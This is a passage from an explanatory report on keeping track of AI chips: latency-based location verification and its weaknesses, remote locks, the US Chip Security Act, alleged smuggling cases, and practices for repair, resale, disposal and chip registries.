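A slow reply proves little about a chip's location, because anyone who controls the chip's network can add delay, and delays can also have innocent causes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A landmark should therefore record a chip that replies slowly as "location unverified" and leave it to an investigator to find out why.

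Routing the reply through a computer in Kuala Lumpur would not help someone hiding a chip in Shenzhen. Only the chip has the key, so the random number still has to travel to Shenzhen and back.

The time the chip takes to sign also adds to the measured delay. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, the landmark can only establish that a chip in the next room is within 1,000 km. The landmark can subtract an allowance for signing, but for every millisecond that the allowance is too long, the chip can be 100 km farther away than the result suggests. The allowance should therefore be no longer than the shortest time that model of chip needs to sign.

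### Precision and false alarms

The limit of 100 km per millisecond is safe but loose, because cables rarely run straight. In an IAPS example, data travelled about 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, although the cities are only about 7,500 km apart.

Landmarks can get tighter distance estimates by timing messages to one another over known distances. An unsigned design outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes drawing a curve that covers about 95 percent of these measurements and using it to convert delay into distance. The result is more useful near a border, but it is no longer a physical limit. Even if the network behaves as it did during calibration, roughly one measurement in 20 will fall outside the curve.

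The outline cites tests that achieved a precision of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of Nvidia's system at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify a country, but too coarse to tell two data centres in one city apart or to direct police to a particular building.

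When a chip is near a border, it is harder to tell which country it is in. Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia are about 100 km apart, so a signal takes about 1 millisecond to travel from one to the other and back, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that.

The outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious pattern persists, since a single bad reading should not trigger an accusation. Investigators can also check the route the messages took and ask the internet provider about recent changes. Owners need to allow the landmark's messages through their data centre's firewall, which will normally block messages from an unfamiliar landmark.

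An owner can also watch for changes in a chip's reply time without knowing its exact distance. Suppose a chip at Northfield AI has replied in about 4 milliseconds for months and then starts taking 9. Somebody may have moved it, or the internet provider may have changed the route. If replies from the other chips in the same room slowed down at the same moment, a route change is much more likely.

### The prototype and the cost

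Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100. They rate the method's effectiveness as high and describe it as non-invasive because no inspector enters the building. The effectiveness rating applies only to chips that are running.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware development would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, citing Brass and Aarne for both figures. The 2024 report by Brass and Aarne gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up the whole system and run it for several years. It assumes a few dozen landmarks, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, fifty landmarks would cost about $375,000 to $1.1 million over three years.

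At those rates, even 500 landmarks would cost at most $3.25 million a year. The higher estimate must therefore assume a much larger network or more spending on each server, perhaps for security and staff. Even so, $12.5 million a year would buy only about 400 chips, so cost is not a strong objection to the method.

### What Nvidia's software does now

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the free monitoring service that owners can use for continuous counting, now also checks location. It assesses whether chips are at authorised sites by combining communication delays with data the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

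That is fewer chips than Megaspeed alone imported, and about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled to China. Until recently, every owner in the system had also chosen to join, and a company planning to divert its chips would not have signed up.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to combat smuggling and diversion. Nvidia has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The software remains optional for everyone else, including companies that run their own servers.

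The protection is weaker for Hopper chips such as the H100, because Fleet Intelligence does not check their signed identities. Without a signature, a fast reply shows only that some computer is nearby. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could extend location checks to Hopper.

A neocloud that buys 5,000 chips could install the software on 4,500 and sell the other 500. To catch this, Nvidia would have to compare the chips that report with the chips it knows the company received, many of which will have come through distributors. The requirement will therefore work much better if distributors and server builders give Nvidia the serial number of every chip they deliver.

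### Ways to defeat the timing, and the remedies

Someone with a faster connection than the landmark's operators expected could make a chip seem closer than it is. A private fibre line can do this when the distance estimate is calibrated on ordinary internet traffic, but not when the estimate uses the limit of 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time. Radio and laser links can exceed even that limit, because signals travel through air and space at nearly 300 km per millisecond in each direction.

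The remedy is to assume that the chip could be up to 150 km away for each millisecond of round trip, a limit no technology can beat. In the Kuala Lumpur example, a 5-millisecond reply would then show that the chip is within 750 km, which still rules out China. This stricter test causes more false alarms. Based on limited experiments with real delays, IAPS suggests that chips that are where they should be might fail it more than half the time. It is therefore practical mainly where a landmark is close to the chip and the nearest forbidden territory is far away.

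Added delay can mislead systems that calculate a chip's position from several landmarks. In a 2010 study that Brass and Aarne cite, researchers moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. Added delay does not help against a fixed time limit, because if a chip must answer a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds to pass, delay can only make it fail.

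An attacker might also take over a landmark and report false times. In another study in the same report, controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Operators can reduce this risk by securing the landmark servers, placing them outside countries likely to interfere with them, and using calculations that tolerate a few false reports. They can also have the landmarks test one another and investigate any that misreport their distance from their neighbours.

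A stolen key is more serious. If somebody extracted a chip's private key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer in the chip's place, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's keys are on the chip itself and that removing one would take highly specialised tools. The article, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), notes that a motivated attacker might still try. The attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip, so a government is a more realistic threat than a cargo gang.

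Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. It would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model before anyone could rely on it for export controls.

A chip registry that recorded locations as well as owners would make all these tricks harder. A smuggler would need to fake a location in the city where each chip is registered, which is more difficult than faking one somewhere outside China. The registry could also expose a copied key, because one chip cannot reply within 5 milliseconds to landmarks in both Singapore and Frankfurt at once.

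### Why a stolen chip may never answer

A chip that is boxed, switched off or disconnected does not reply. The hardware that disappeared between Oakland and Texas was in that condition, so reply times would not have helped anyone follow the truck. Most cargo stolen from trucks and warehouses is in the same condition.

The chips may also not respond to location checks after the thief sells them. A buyer who knows they are stolen has no reason to install monitoring software or open a firewall for a landmark server, and can run AI models on a private network with no internet connection. IAPS describes location checks as a way for owners to prove where their chips are, and explicitly not as a way for outsiders to monitor chips without the owner's cooperation.

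Stolen chips might still turn up if an innocent second-hand buyer enrols them in a monitoring service. The service's operator would have to check every newly enrolled chip against a list of reported thefts, and the original owner would need to have recorded the chips' identities before losing them.

A chip's failure to respond is more informative in cases of diversion, because the seller knows who bought the chip. A sales contract could require each chip to respond from its declared site within, say, 60 days of delivery. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, servers that had gone to China could not have replied promptly to a landmark in Southeast Asia, and the dummy servers could not have replied at all. The buyer could have claimed that the servers were still in storage, but that excuse would have been less believable after two months. Once chips are in service, owners should have to report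 resale, disposal or long shutdowns in advance, as the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests.

### Three ways to make a stolen chip useless

Thieves would have less reason to steal AI chips if the chips stopped working once stolen. Mobile phones offer a precedent. Every phone has an identification number, and networks can refuse to connect a phone that its owner has reported stolen. The precedent is only partial, because an AI chip can do valuable work without a network and a phone is of limited use without one.

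| Method | How it works | Effect on a disconnected chip | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote lock | The chip shuts down when it receives a signed command | None, because the command never arrives | Needs new firmware or hardware |
| Expiring licence | The chip stops unless it receives a new signed permission | Stops when the current permission runs out | Needs research and development |
| Refusal of support | The maker denies updates, repairs and warranty service to a reported serial number | The chip keeps working with the software it already has | Possible now |

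Refusing support is cheap and carries little risk, but it is weak because a buyer can keep using old drivers and may never need a repair. It should still lower the resale price somewhat, especially for a 72-chip rack, which is hard to maintain without the maker's help.

Only an expiring licence reliably affects a thief who keeps the chip offline. The main technical difficulty is determining when the licence has expired, because the chip's clock has to keep accurate time for months, even if the holder tampers with it or cuts the power. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that replaces the clock with a usage allowance. Every calculation reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero, the chip needs a new signed licence. An owner with an isolated network could bring in the new licence on a memory stick.

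In Petrie's design, small security blocks are spread across the chip. They check the licence, and each controls part of the circuitry the chip needs to work. A block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Disabling one block would achieve little, so an attacker would have to defeat thousands.

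Nobody could add these blocks to chips already in use. Ansari classifies this kind of hardware metering as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for wide deployment. Even if work began today, most chips would lack the blocks until the early 2030s.

A lock could also slow the chip instead of stopping it. One proposal is to slow a suspect chip's connections to other chips until its owner explains the problem. A large training job would slow severely, but smaller tasks could continue. This restriction is a sensible first response when the only evidence is a series of slow replies.

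### What could go wrong with a lock

A lock can disable chips that belong to honest owners. Suppose a million chips renew their licences once a month, and one renewal in 100,000 fails by mistake. Ten chips would stop working each month, far fewer than ordinary faults would disable. A broken licence server or an expired certificate would be much worse, because every chip due for renewal would stop at once. A grace period would give engineers time to fix the fault, but thieves would also have longer to use or sell stolen chips.

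A system for disabling chips remotely would attract attackers. Anyone who could issue false shutdown commands might disable data centres in many countries on the same day. Licences that expire unless renewed need no shutdown command, but an attacker could still disable chips by blocking renewals. Requiring two or three separate organisations to approve each shutdown would make errors and attacks less likely, but it would also slow the response to a real theft.

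Governments might use a remote lock for purposes other than stopping theft. If an American company could disable chips in Malaysia, the US government could order it to do so during a trade dispute. A promise never to do this would not bind the next administration. Foreign buyers would therefore have good reason to consider Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, even if their chips were slower.

How serious these dangers are depends largely on who controls the lock. If the owner controls it, as with a phone, the victim of a theft can lock the chips without giving any government access. But an owner-controlled lock cannot prevent diversion, because an owner who sells chips illegally will not lock them. Only a lock controlled by the maker or a government could do that, and foreign buyers have the most reason to fear that kind. Laws to prevent theft and laws to enforce export controls should therefore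 distinguish between the two kinds of lock.

A lock used only in transit would be safer still. The chips would leave the factory inactive, and the owner would activate them once with a code after scanning them at the receiving dock. Thieves who robbed the truck would get hardware worth little more than its spare parts. After activation, nobody could turn the chips off remotely, so the system would give neither hackers nor governments lasting control. It would not prevent later thefts from a data centre or diversion by the owner. But the largest known thefts of AI hardware happened in transit, so the lock might remove much of the reward for theft with only a small part of the risk of a lasting remote off switch.

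### Nvidia, China and the kill-switch dispute

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Congress had not passed any such requirement, so the proposal alone caused Nvidia trouble with a major customer.

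Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded within a week in a public post, writing that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a control the user cannot remove is a flaw that hackers could find, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He contrasted such a control with phone-locking software, which the phone's user controls.

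Critics of tracking also compare it to the Clipper Chip, a US government proposal of the 1990s that would have given officials access to encrypted communications. Supporters reply that a location check gives no access to the data on a chip, and that iPhones already have location features and let owners disable stolen phones. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a check would not even reveal the chip's exact location. Location checks might also help exports if they made the US government more willing to approve sales to countries it now considers risky.

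The supporters' reply is convincing for location checks, which Nvidia has since started using itself, but much less so for locks. The iPhone comparison supports a lock that the owner controls, which Reber's argument does not rule out. It does not address his objection to a lock that a company or government could use against the owner's wishes.

Location checks may reduce some foreign buyers' trust even if they can't disable chips. In July 2026, Beijing condemned the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing has its own reasons to discourage the use of American chips, so buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf may react differently. Chipmakers can reassure buyers by stating exactly what data the software sends and publishing its code, as Nvidia promised to do for the part of its monitoring service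 that runs on customers' machines.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House a few days later. The original bill would have required a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a broader version in March 2026.

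That version gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable with methods feasible when the bill becomes law. A company could comply with this clause by using a mechanism that detects diversion but can't disable the chip.

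A company might not have to time any replies either. The committee's definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits or inventories, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. With advance notice, a company could stage dummy servers, as has allegedly been done. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring short-notice visits and signed replies from running chips.

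Companies disagree, at least in public, about what is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable, because the company would be unlikely to require customers to use a location service it thought could not work.

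Congress has since attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the late momentum partly to questions from both parties about whether Nvidia's leaders had complied with export law.

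The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December. The text includes the Chip Security Act, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) confirms that the text requires businesses to track their chips and reports that the House could vote that week.

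On 8 December the act was close to becoming law but still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. If it passes this month with the March deadline intact, Commerce will have until about December 2027 to impose the requirement. Exporters should check the deadline and the permitted methods against the negotiated text. Meanwhile, they can record each chip's identity before shipping it and include a right to location checks in their sales contracts. Both steps would be useful under any version of the act.

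## Repair, resale and disposal

A chip can drop out of every record even when its owner lawfully sends it to a repairer, a buyer or a recycler. The owner stops counting it the day it leaves, and the company that receives it may never start counting it.

### Repair swaps

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications study that Avellar and Grunewald cite is the best public guide to how often data centres replace AI chips. At the study's rate of about 0.45 percent a year, a company with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, or nearly nine a week. If each faulty module took six weeks to get from the rack to the maker, about 52 would be on their way at any time. Replacing those would cost about $1.6 million at $31,000 each.

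The replacement rate is uncertain because it amounts to fewer than five replacements a year among the study's 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs. Even three years of observation would produce only about 14, which would be consistent with a true annual rate anywhere from 0.24 to 0.74 percent, or 240 to 740 replacements a year for 100,000 chips. An owner should switch to its own rate once it has a year of records. If a site normally replaces 45 modules a year, chance alone would produce 65 or more in only about three years out of a thousand, so somebody should explain a total that high.

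Warranty claims usually go through the server builder. A swap that keeps the records intact goes like this:

1. Staff save the error log and read the module's serial number and UUID if it still responds. If it is dead, they use the label and the last good reading.
2. The server builder issues a return number, and staff add it to the module's entry.
3. The builder or maker confirms by serial number that the module has arrived. If it keeps the module, the owner closes the entry as "returned to maker" and does not delete it.
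4. The replacement gets its own entry, which names the module it replaces. Like any delivery, it stays "expected" until staff have scanned and tested it.

Suppose the repair firm cannot fix GM-7105, the module that Northfield AI sent away on 19 November, and passes it to the maker under warranty.

| Date | Event | Status of GM-7105 | Status of GM-8412, the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Repair firm sends the failed module to the maker | In transit to maker | Expected |
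| 8 December | Harbour Colocation scans and tests the replacement | In transit to maker | Spare |
| 11 December | Maker confirms receipt by serial number | Returned to maker | Spare |

For three days, Northfield's records show one more module than it is entitled to keep. This is normal when a replacement arrives before the old module leaves, and nobody should delete the old entry to make the count match.

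The most damaging shortcut is to type the new serial number over the old one. The server's eight modules then match the eight serials on record, so the next count balances, but the failed module no longer has a record and nobody would look for it if a courier sold it. The server builder may eventually bill Northfield for a module it never got back. The accounts department should send any such bill to the asset manager before paying it.

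A repairer may also replace the GPU but keep the board, so that the module comes back with its old label. Its board serial will match the inventory, but its UUID and certificate will not. The repairer's report should explain the change, because an unexplained mismatch looks like theft.

Sending a module to a depot in another country is an export, and so is sending a replacement back. The owner should therefore check whether each shipment needs a licence.

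### Selling used chips

A careful seller goes through six steps:

1. **Title.** Confirm that the company owns the chips. It may have leased them, or pledged them to a lender as security for a loan. In that case, the lender must release them in writing, by serial number.
2. **Buyer's identity.** Look up the buyer's registration, owners and line of business, and compare the names with the US government's lists of restricted parties. Ask where the chips will run and who supplies the power there.
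3. **End-use statement.** Get a signed statement of who will use the chips, where and for what. It should bind the buyer to get the same statement from anyone it sells to.
4. **Export check.** Find out whether the model, destination and user require a licence, even if the same sale needed none last year.
5. **Serial list.** Read the serial numbers from the running hardware and attach them to the invoice.
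6. **Receipt.** Change the owner in the inventory only when the buyer has confirmed every serial number. Keep the file for at least five years, as US export rules require.

The export check now matters more. The Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 that advanced chips would need a licence for export to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A seller should read the official rule before relying on the exemption.

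A buyer's signed statement about where servers will go is weak evidence by itself. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company and signed a certificate that they were not going to China. When a colleague had asked earlier for details of the company's customers and revenue, English allegedly replied that he had faked them weeks before.

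The sale stopped because the seller and the chip maker asked ordinary questions. Before a compliance review, English asked the seller to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the Thai user. By then English had paid more than $20 million, which gave the seller a strong reason to accept a poor explanation. Sellers should verify the end user before they take a deposit.

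Two months later, English allegedly tried again with a second Thai company and an order for 500 servers, which also fell through. A list of refused customers should therefore include the people involved as well as their companies. All three defendants are presumed innocent.

### The Florida case

In November 2025, federal agents arrested four people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips through a supposed estate agency. This account follows the Justice Department's summary of the indictment, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

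Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa, Florida, company that never took part in a property deal. Ho, Li and Jing Chen allegedly found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and another US company, according to Fortune (2025). Brian Raymond allegedly supplied the GPUs through his Alabama electronics company.

Prosecutors say the group exported 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, as part of a scheme that routed chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips and the other of 50 H200 chips. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China, used fake contracts and never applied for an export licence.

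At least one defendant has since admitted guilt. Axelbank (2026), in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*, reported on 8 December that a Tampa man who used a fake real estate office to smuggle AI technology to China had pleaded guilty to federal export violations. Ho and Chen both lived in Tampa. The other defendants are presumed innocent unless they plead guilty or are convicted.

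FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that after the arrests, Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in charge, asked what a Tampa realty company was doing sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. A seller would normally be able to ask that at the first order. If the indictment is right, though, the seller, Raymond, was part of the scheme, so only his firm's suppliers could have raised the question, and they would have needed to know who his customers were.

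A buyer with a US address may still smuggle chips abroad. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Justice Department. Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million, The Wire China reports. Lenovo called it a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and the court documents contain no indication that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

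A sale between two US addresses normally needs no export licence, so no government official has to check the buyer. Janford and Hao Global were both American companies. If the new exemption for buyers with US headquarters works as described, a front company might try to use it too.

### Who is liable after a resale

Liability depends on what each company did and what it knew.

| Company | When US export rules make it liable |
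|---|---|
| Maker, server builder or distributor that sold lawfully | It had "knowledge" that its customer meant to divert the chips |
| Reseller that exports without a required licence | In a civil case, even if it did not know that it needed one |
| Foreign reseller | On the same terms, because US law follows the goods |
| Later buyer, carrier or repair firm | It deals with chips that it knows are part of a violation |

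Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, not just being certain of it. Investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that someone ignored known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. Criminal cases are harder to prove because prosecutors must show that the defendant acted wilfully. The Florida defendants face up to 20 years in prison for each export violation.

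BIS calls the warning signs that a seller must ask about "red flags". Avellar and Grunewald give the examples of an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs and a configuration that would not suit the declared location. Other examples in BIS guidance include:

- a customer with little or no business background
- an offer of cash for expensive goods that buyers would normally finance
- a refusal of routine installation or maintenance
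- a freight forwarder named as the final destination

The seller must resolve any red flag before shipping, and the employee who clears the sale should write down the question, the answer and the evidence. If there is no red flag, BIS guidance generally lets a seller rely on what the customer says, so a smuggler mainly needs a believable story for the next seller in the chain.

Tracing becomes weaker with each resale. Nvidia's chips pass through a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and then through many small resellers around the world. Each seller may know only its own customer, and each keeps its own records, perhaps in a country where US officials cannot demand them. Resellers also split large orders and combine small ones, so quantities no longer match from one sale to the next.

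If each seller passes on accurate serial numbers for 90 percent of the chips it handles, then after four sales the records would connect only about 66 percent (0.9⁴) of the chips to their first buyer. Smuggled chips would be overrepresented in the missing third, because smugglers have a strong incentive to withhold serial numbers.

Better customer checks reduce this problem but don't solve it. Avellar and Grunewald favour software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted companies, but point out that it can screen a buyer before export and cannot show what happens to the chips later. A seller that wants this information has to require it in the contract, for example by making the buyer report any resale within ten days, with serial numbers and the new owner's name.

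### Buying second-hand

An honest buyer can lose money on a stolen chip. In the United States and Britain, a thief generally cannot pass on ownership, so the original owner may be able to reclaim the chip without paying the buyer for it.

| Check | What the buyer should get | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of ownership | The first invoice, every later one, and any lender's release | Invoices without serial numbers, or a gap between owners |
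| Identity of the hardware | Serial number, UUID and signed reply, read from the running chip | The seller offers only photographs or a spreadsheet |
| Warranty status | The server builder's or maker's answer for each serial number | The maker has already replaced that module |
| Price | Quotes for the same model, age and condition | An offer far below the others |

EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in a Houston case allege a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand called SANDKYAN. If software detects Nvidia chips in a machine with an unfamiliar label, the buyer should stop and ask why.

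The warranty check can show that a module was diverted from the repair chain. A module that the maker has replaced should be at the maker's depot or destroyed. If it is for sale, someone took it on the way to the depot, or a recycler sold it instead of destroying it. The maker may refuse to name the registered customer, but the buyer can at least ask whether the serial number is genuine and whether anyone has reported a problem with it. A warranty may not transfer to a new owner, so a missing warranty alone does not prove that the module was diverted.

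A low price can have a legitimate cause. Used chips lose value when a new model appears, and a bankrupt company may sell cheaply because it needs cash quickly. A sensible rule is to get three quotes and require a written explanation for any offer more than about 30 percent below the lowest. The buyer can also put the payment in escrow, where a third party holds it until the chips pass the tests.

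It is unclear whether anyone keeps a public list of stolen AI chips. In the United States, police can enter the serial numbers of stolen goods in the FBI's National Crime Information Center database, but the public cannot search it. A buyer with doubts can ask the local police to check the serial numbers, but no match means only that nobody has reported those numbers as stolen.

### Disposal and salvage

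Rules for retired computers mostly concern data. NIST's guidelines on sanitising storage media describe three levels: overwriting the data, removing it so thoroughly that even a laboratory cannot recover it, and destroying the device. These methods matter for a server's drives. Staff should also reset the server's management controller and network equipment, which may hold passwords. A GPU keeps no data without power, so protecting data is seldom a good reason to shred a working one.

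Some companies shred everything anyway because a single rule is easier to follow. Their finance departments then list valuable chips as worthless. Selling the working chips through the six steps above brings in money and gives each one a new owner on record. Shredding makes more sense when a chip is beyond repair or the owner cannot find a buyer it trusts.

A disposal firm needs as much checking as a buyer. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage business $35 million over its disposal of retired equipment. The brokerage had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to handle thousands of drives and servers. The mover sold many of them to another company, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them.

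A certificate of destruction is the disposal firm's statement that it has destroyed the equipment. A useful certificate lists every serial number and the method, date, place and person responsible. Some certificates give only a weight or a number of pallets. If Northfield sent 64 retired modules for shredding and received a certificate for "one pallet of IT equipment", it could not tell whether the firm had shredded all 64 or kept ten and filled the space with old power supplies.

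Even a complete list shows only what the recycler wrote down. For a load this valuable, Northfield should send a witness who does not work for the department that retired the chips:

1. The witness scans each module and compares it with the disposal list.
2. A worker removes the heat sink, and the witness checks that the processor is still on the board.
3. The module goes straight into the shredder while a camera records both the label and the machine.
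4. The witness signs the certificate on site, and the asset manager then marks those serial numbers as destroyed.

One employee can scan and open 64 modules in a little over five hours, at five minutes each. If the modules are worth $3,000 apiece second-hand, that day's work protects $192,000 of hardware.

The second step is needed because a skilled workshop can remove the GPU and, on many workstation cards, the memory chips, and solder them onto another board. The printed serial number stays on the old board, which is then shredded as planned. An inventory that records only board serials would show the whole module as destroyed while its most valuable part was running somewhere else.

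Ordinary server memory is much easier to reuse than the high-speed memory in most data-centre modules, which the maker packages together with the processor. Server memory plugs into sockets, and anyone can pull out a few sticks in a minute. Staff should count it before the server leaves and list it separately on the disposal form. Empty sockets, missing heat sinks and scratched solder on supposedly complete boards are reasons to stop a load.

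If a serial number or UUID marked "destroyed" reappears in a warranty claim or a monitoring service, the owner should treat the chip as stolen. The owner can notice this only if it still has its records of destroyed chips, so it should never delete those records.

### Proposals for a chip registry

If a chip's next owner keeps no records, the previous owner's records are no longer enough to track it. Several researchers have therefore proposed a chip registry, a central record of each chip's serial number, owner and location that is updated at every transfer.

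The idea came from work on AI treaties and export controls, where preventing theft was at most a secondary benefit. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit wanted governments to be able to verify compliance with rules on training large AI models. He included monitoring of the chip supply chain so that nobody could secretly collect enough untracked chips to break the rules. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald applied the idea to export enforcement, combining a registry with random inspections.

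*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much larger system as part of a way to pause dangerous AI training. One registry would cover what factories make and sell, and each finished chip would have a chain-of-custody record. Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler system, mainly so that BIS can choose chips for random return requests.

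| Question | Avellar and Grunewald | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What does it record? | Serial numbers and owners, ideally including re-exports | Production and sales, then each chip's owner, location, declared use and transfers |
| Who runs it? | BIS | A new international body |
| How does someone check it? | Requests for random chips, and comparison with other reports | Routine and surprise audits, factory logs, customs records and automatic alerts |
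| What follows a mismatch? | An investigation or site visit | National authorities can seize chips or cut off firmware updates and supplies |

The factory record would be more reliable than later entries, because few companies make these chips and an auditor can compare their reported output with the number of wafers processed and modules shipped. Later entries depend on owners, who may lie or forget to report a sale. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a blockchain, a shared ledger that is difficult to alter. It would preserve false entries as well as true ones, so inspections would still be necessary.

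A better safeguard is to require both parties to confirm each transfer and the chip to sign a fresh challenge for the new owner. The seller would remain responsible for the chip until the buyer accepted it. In the Florida case, Janford would have had 400 A100s registered in its name but no data centre to house them. It could have kept them registered in Tampa and said nothing, so the registry would have helped only if an official had asked to see some of them.

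BIS can require US exporters to report chip sales, but it needs foreign companies and governments to report later sales. Avellar and Grunewald accept that this may not be possible everywhere. The international body that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would face the same difficulty, since it might have no power over governments that refused to take part. A partial registry would still be useful if chipmakers refused warranty service for unregistered chips, because honest second-hand buyers would then insist on registration.

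A complete registry of chip owners would reveal who Nvidia's customers are and how much computing power each of them has. Cloud companies treat both as secrets, and foreign governments may not want the US government to know them. The agency running the registry could show inspectors only the records for sites they are about to visit, and publish only totals. This would reassure companies more than governments, because the agency could still read everything.

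**Chips already sold.** A registry that begins with new chips would leave out millions of older ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests locating existing chips through owners' declarations and physical inspections, then monitoring them from that point. Makers' sales records could provide an initial list to check the declarations against. Smugglers would not declare their chips, but these omissions would matter less over time. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, chips sold before the registry began would account for at most an eighth of it after three years, though they would still be worth stealing.

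A registry that shows where every expensive chip is would be very useful to a cargo gang or a dishonest employee. Al Ramiah and colleagues want it to include the location where each chip operates. For most purposes the registry needs only the city, and a separate system could hold the street address. Chips are most exposed during shipment, so the registry should show a transfer only to the two companies involved until the chips have arrived.

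A second-hand buyer could check who owns a chip without seeing the database. The buyer would connect the chip, have it sign a challenge from the registry, and get one of three answers: the seller is the registered owner, someone else is, or the owner has reported the chip stolen. Because the check requires the chip itself, a thief could not use the service to search for other people's hardware.

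## What to do when chips go missing

A registry, a repair desk or a second-hand buyer can recognise a stolen chip only if someone has reported its serial number. Before any loss, the owner should decide who will make each report and keep the names and phone numbers on one page.

### The first 24 hours

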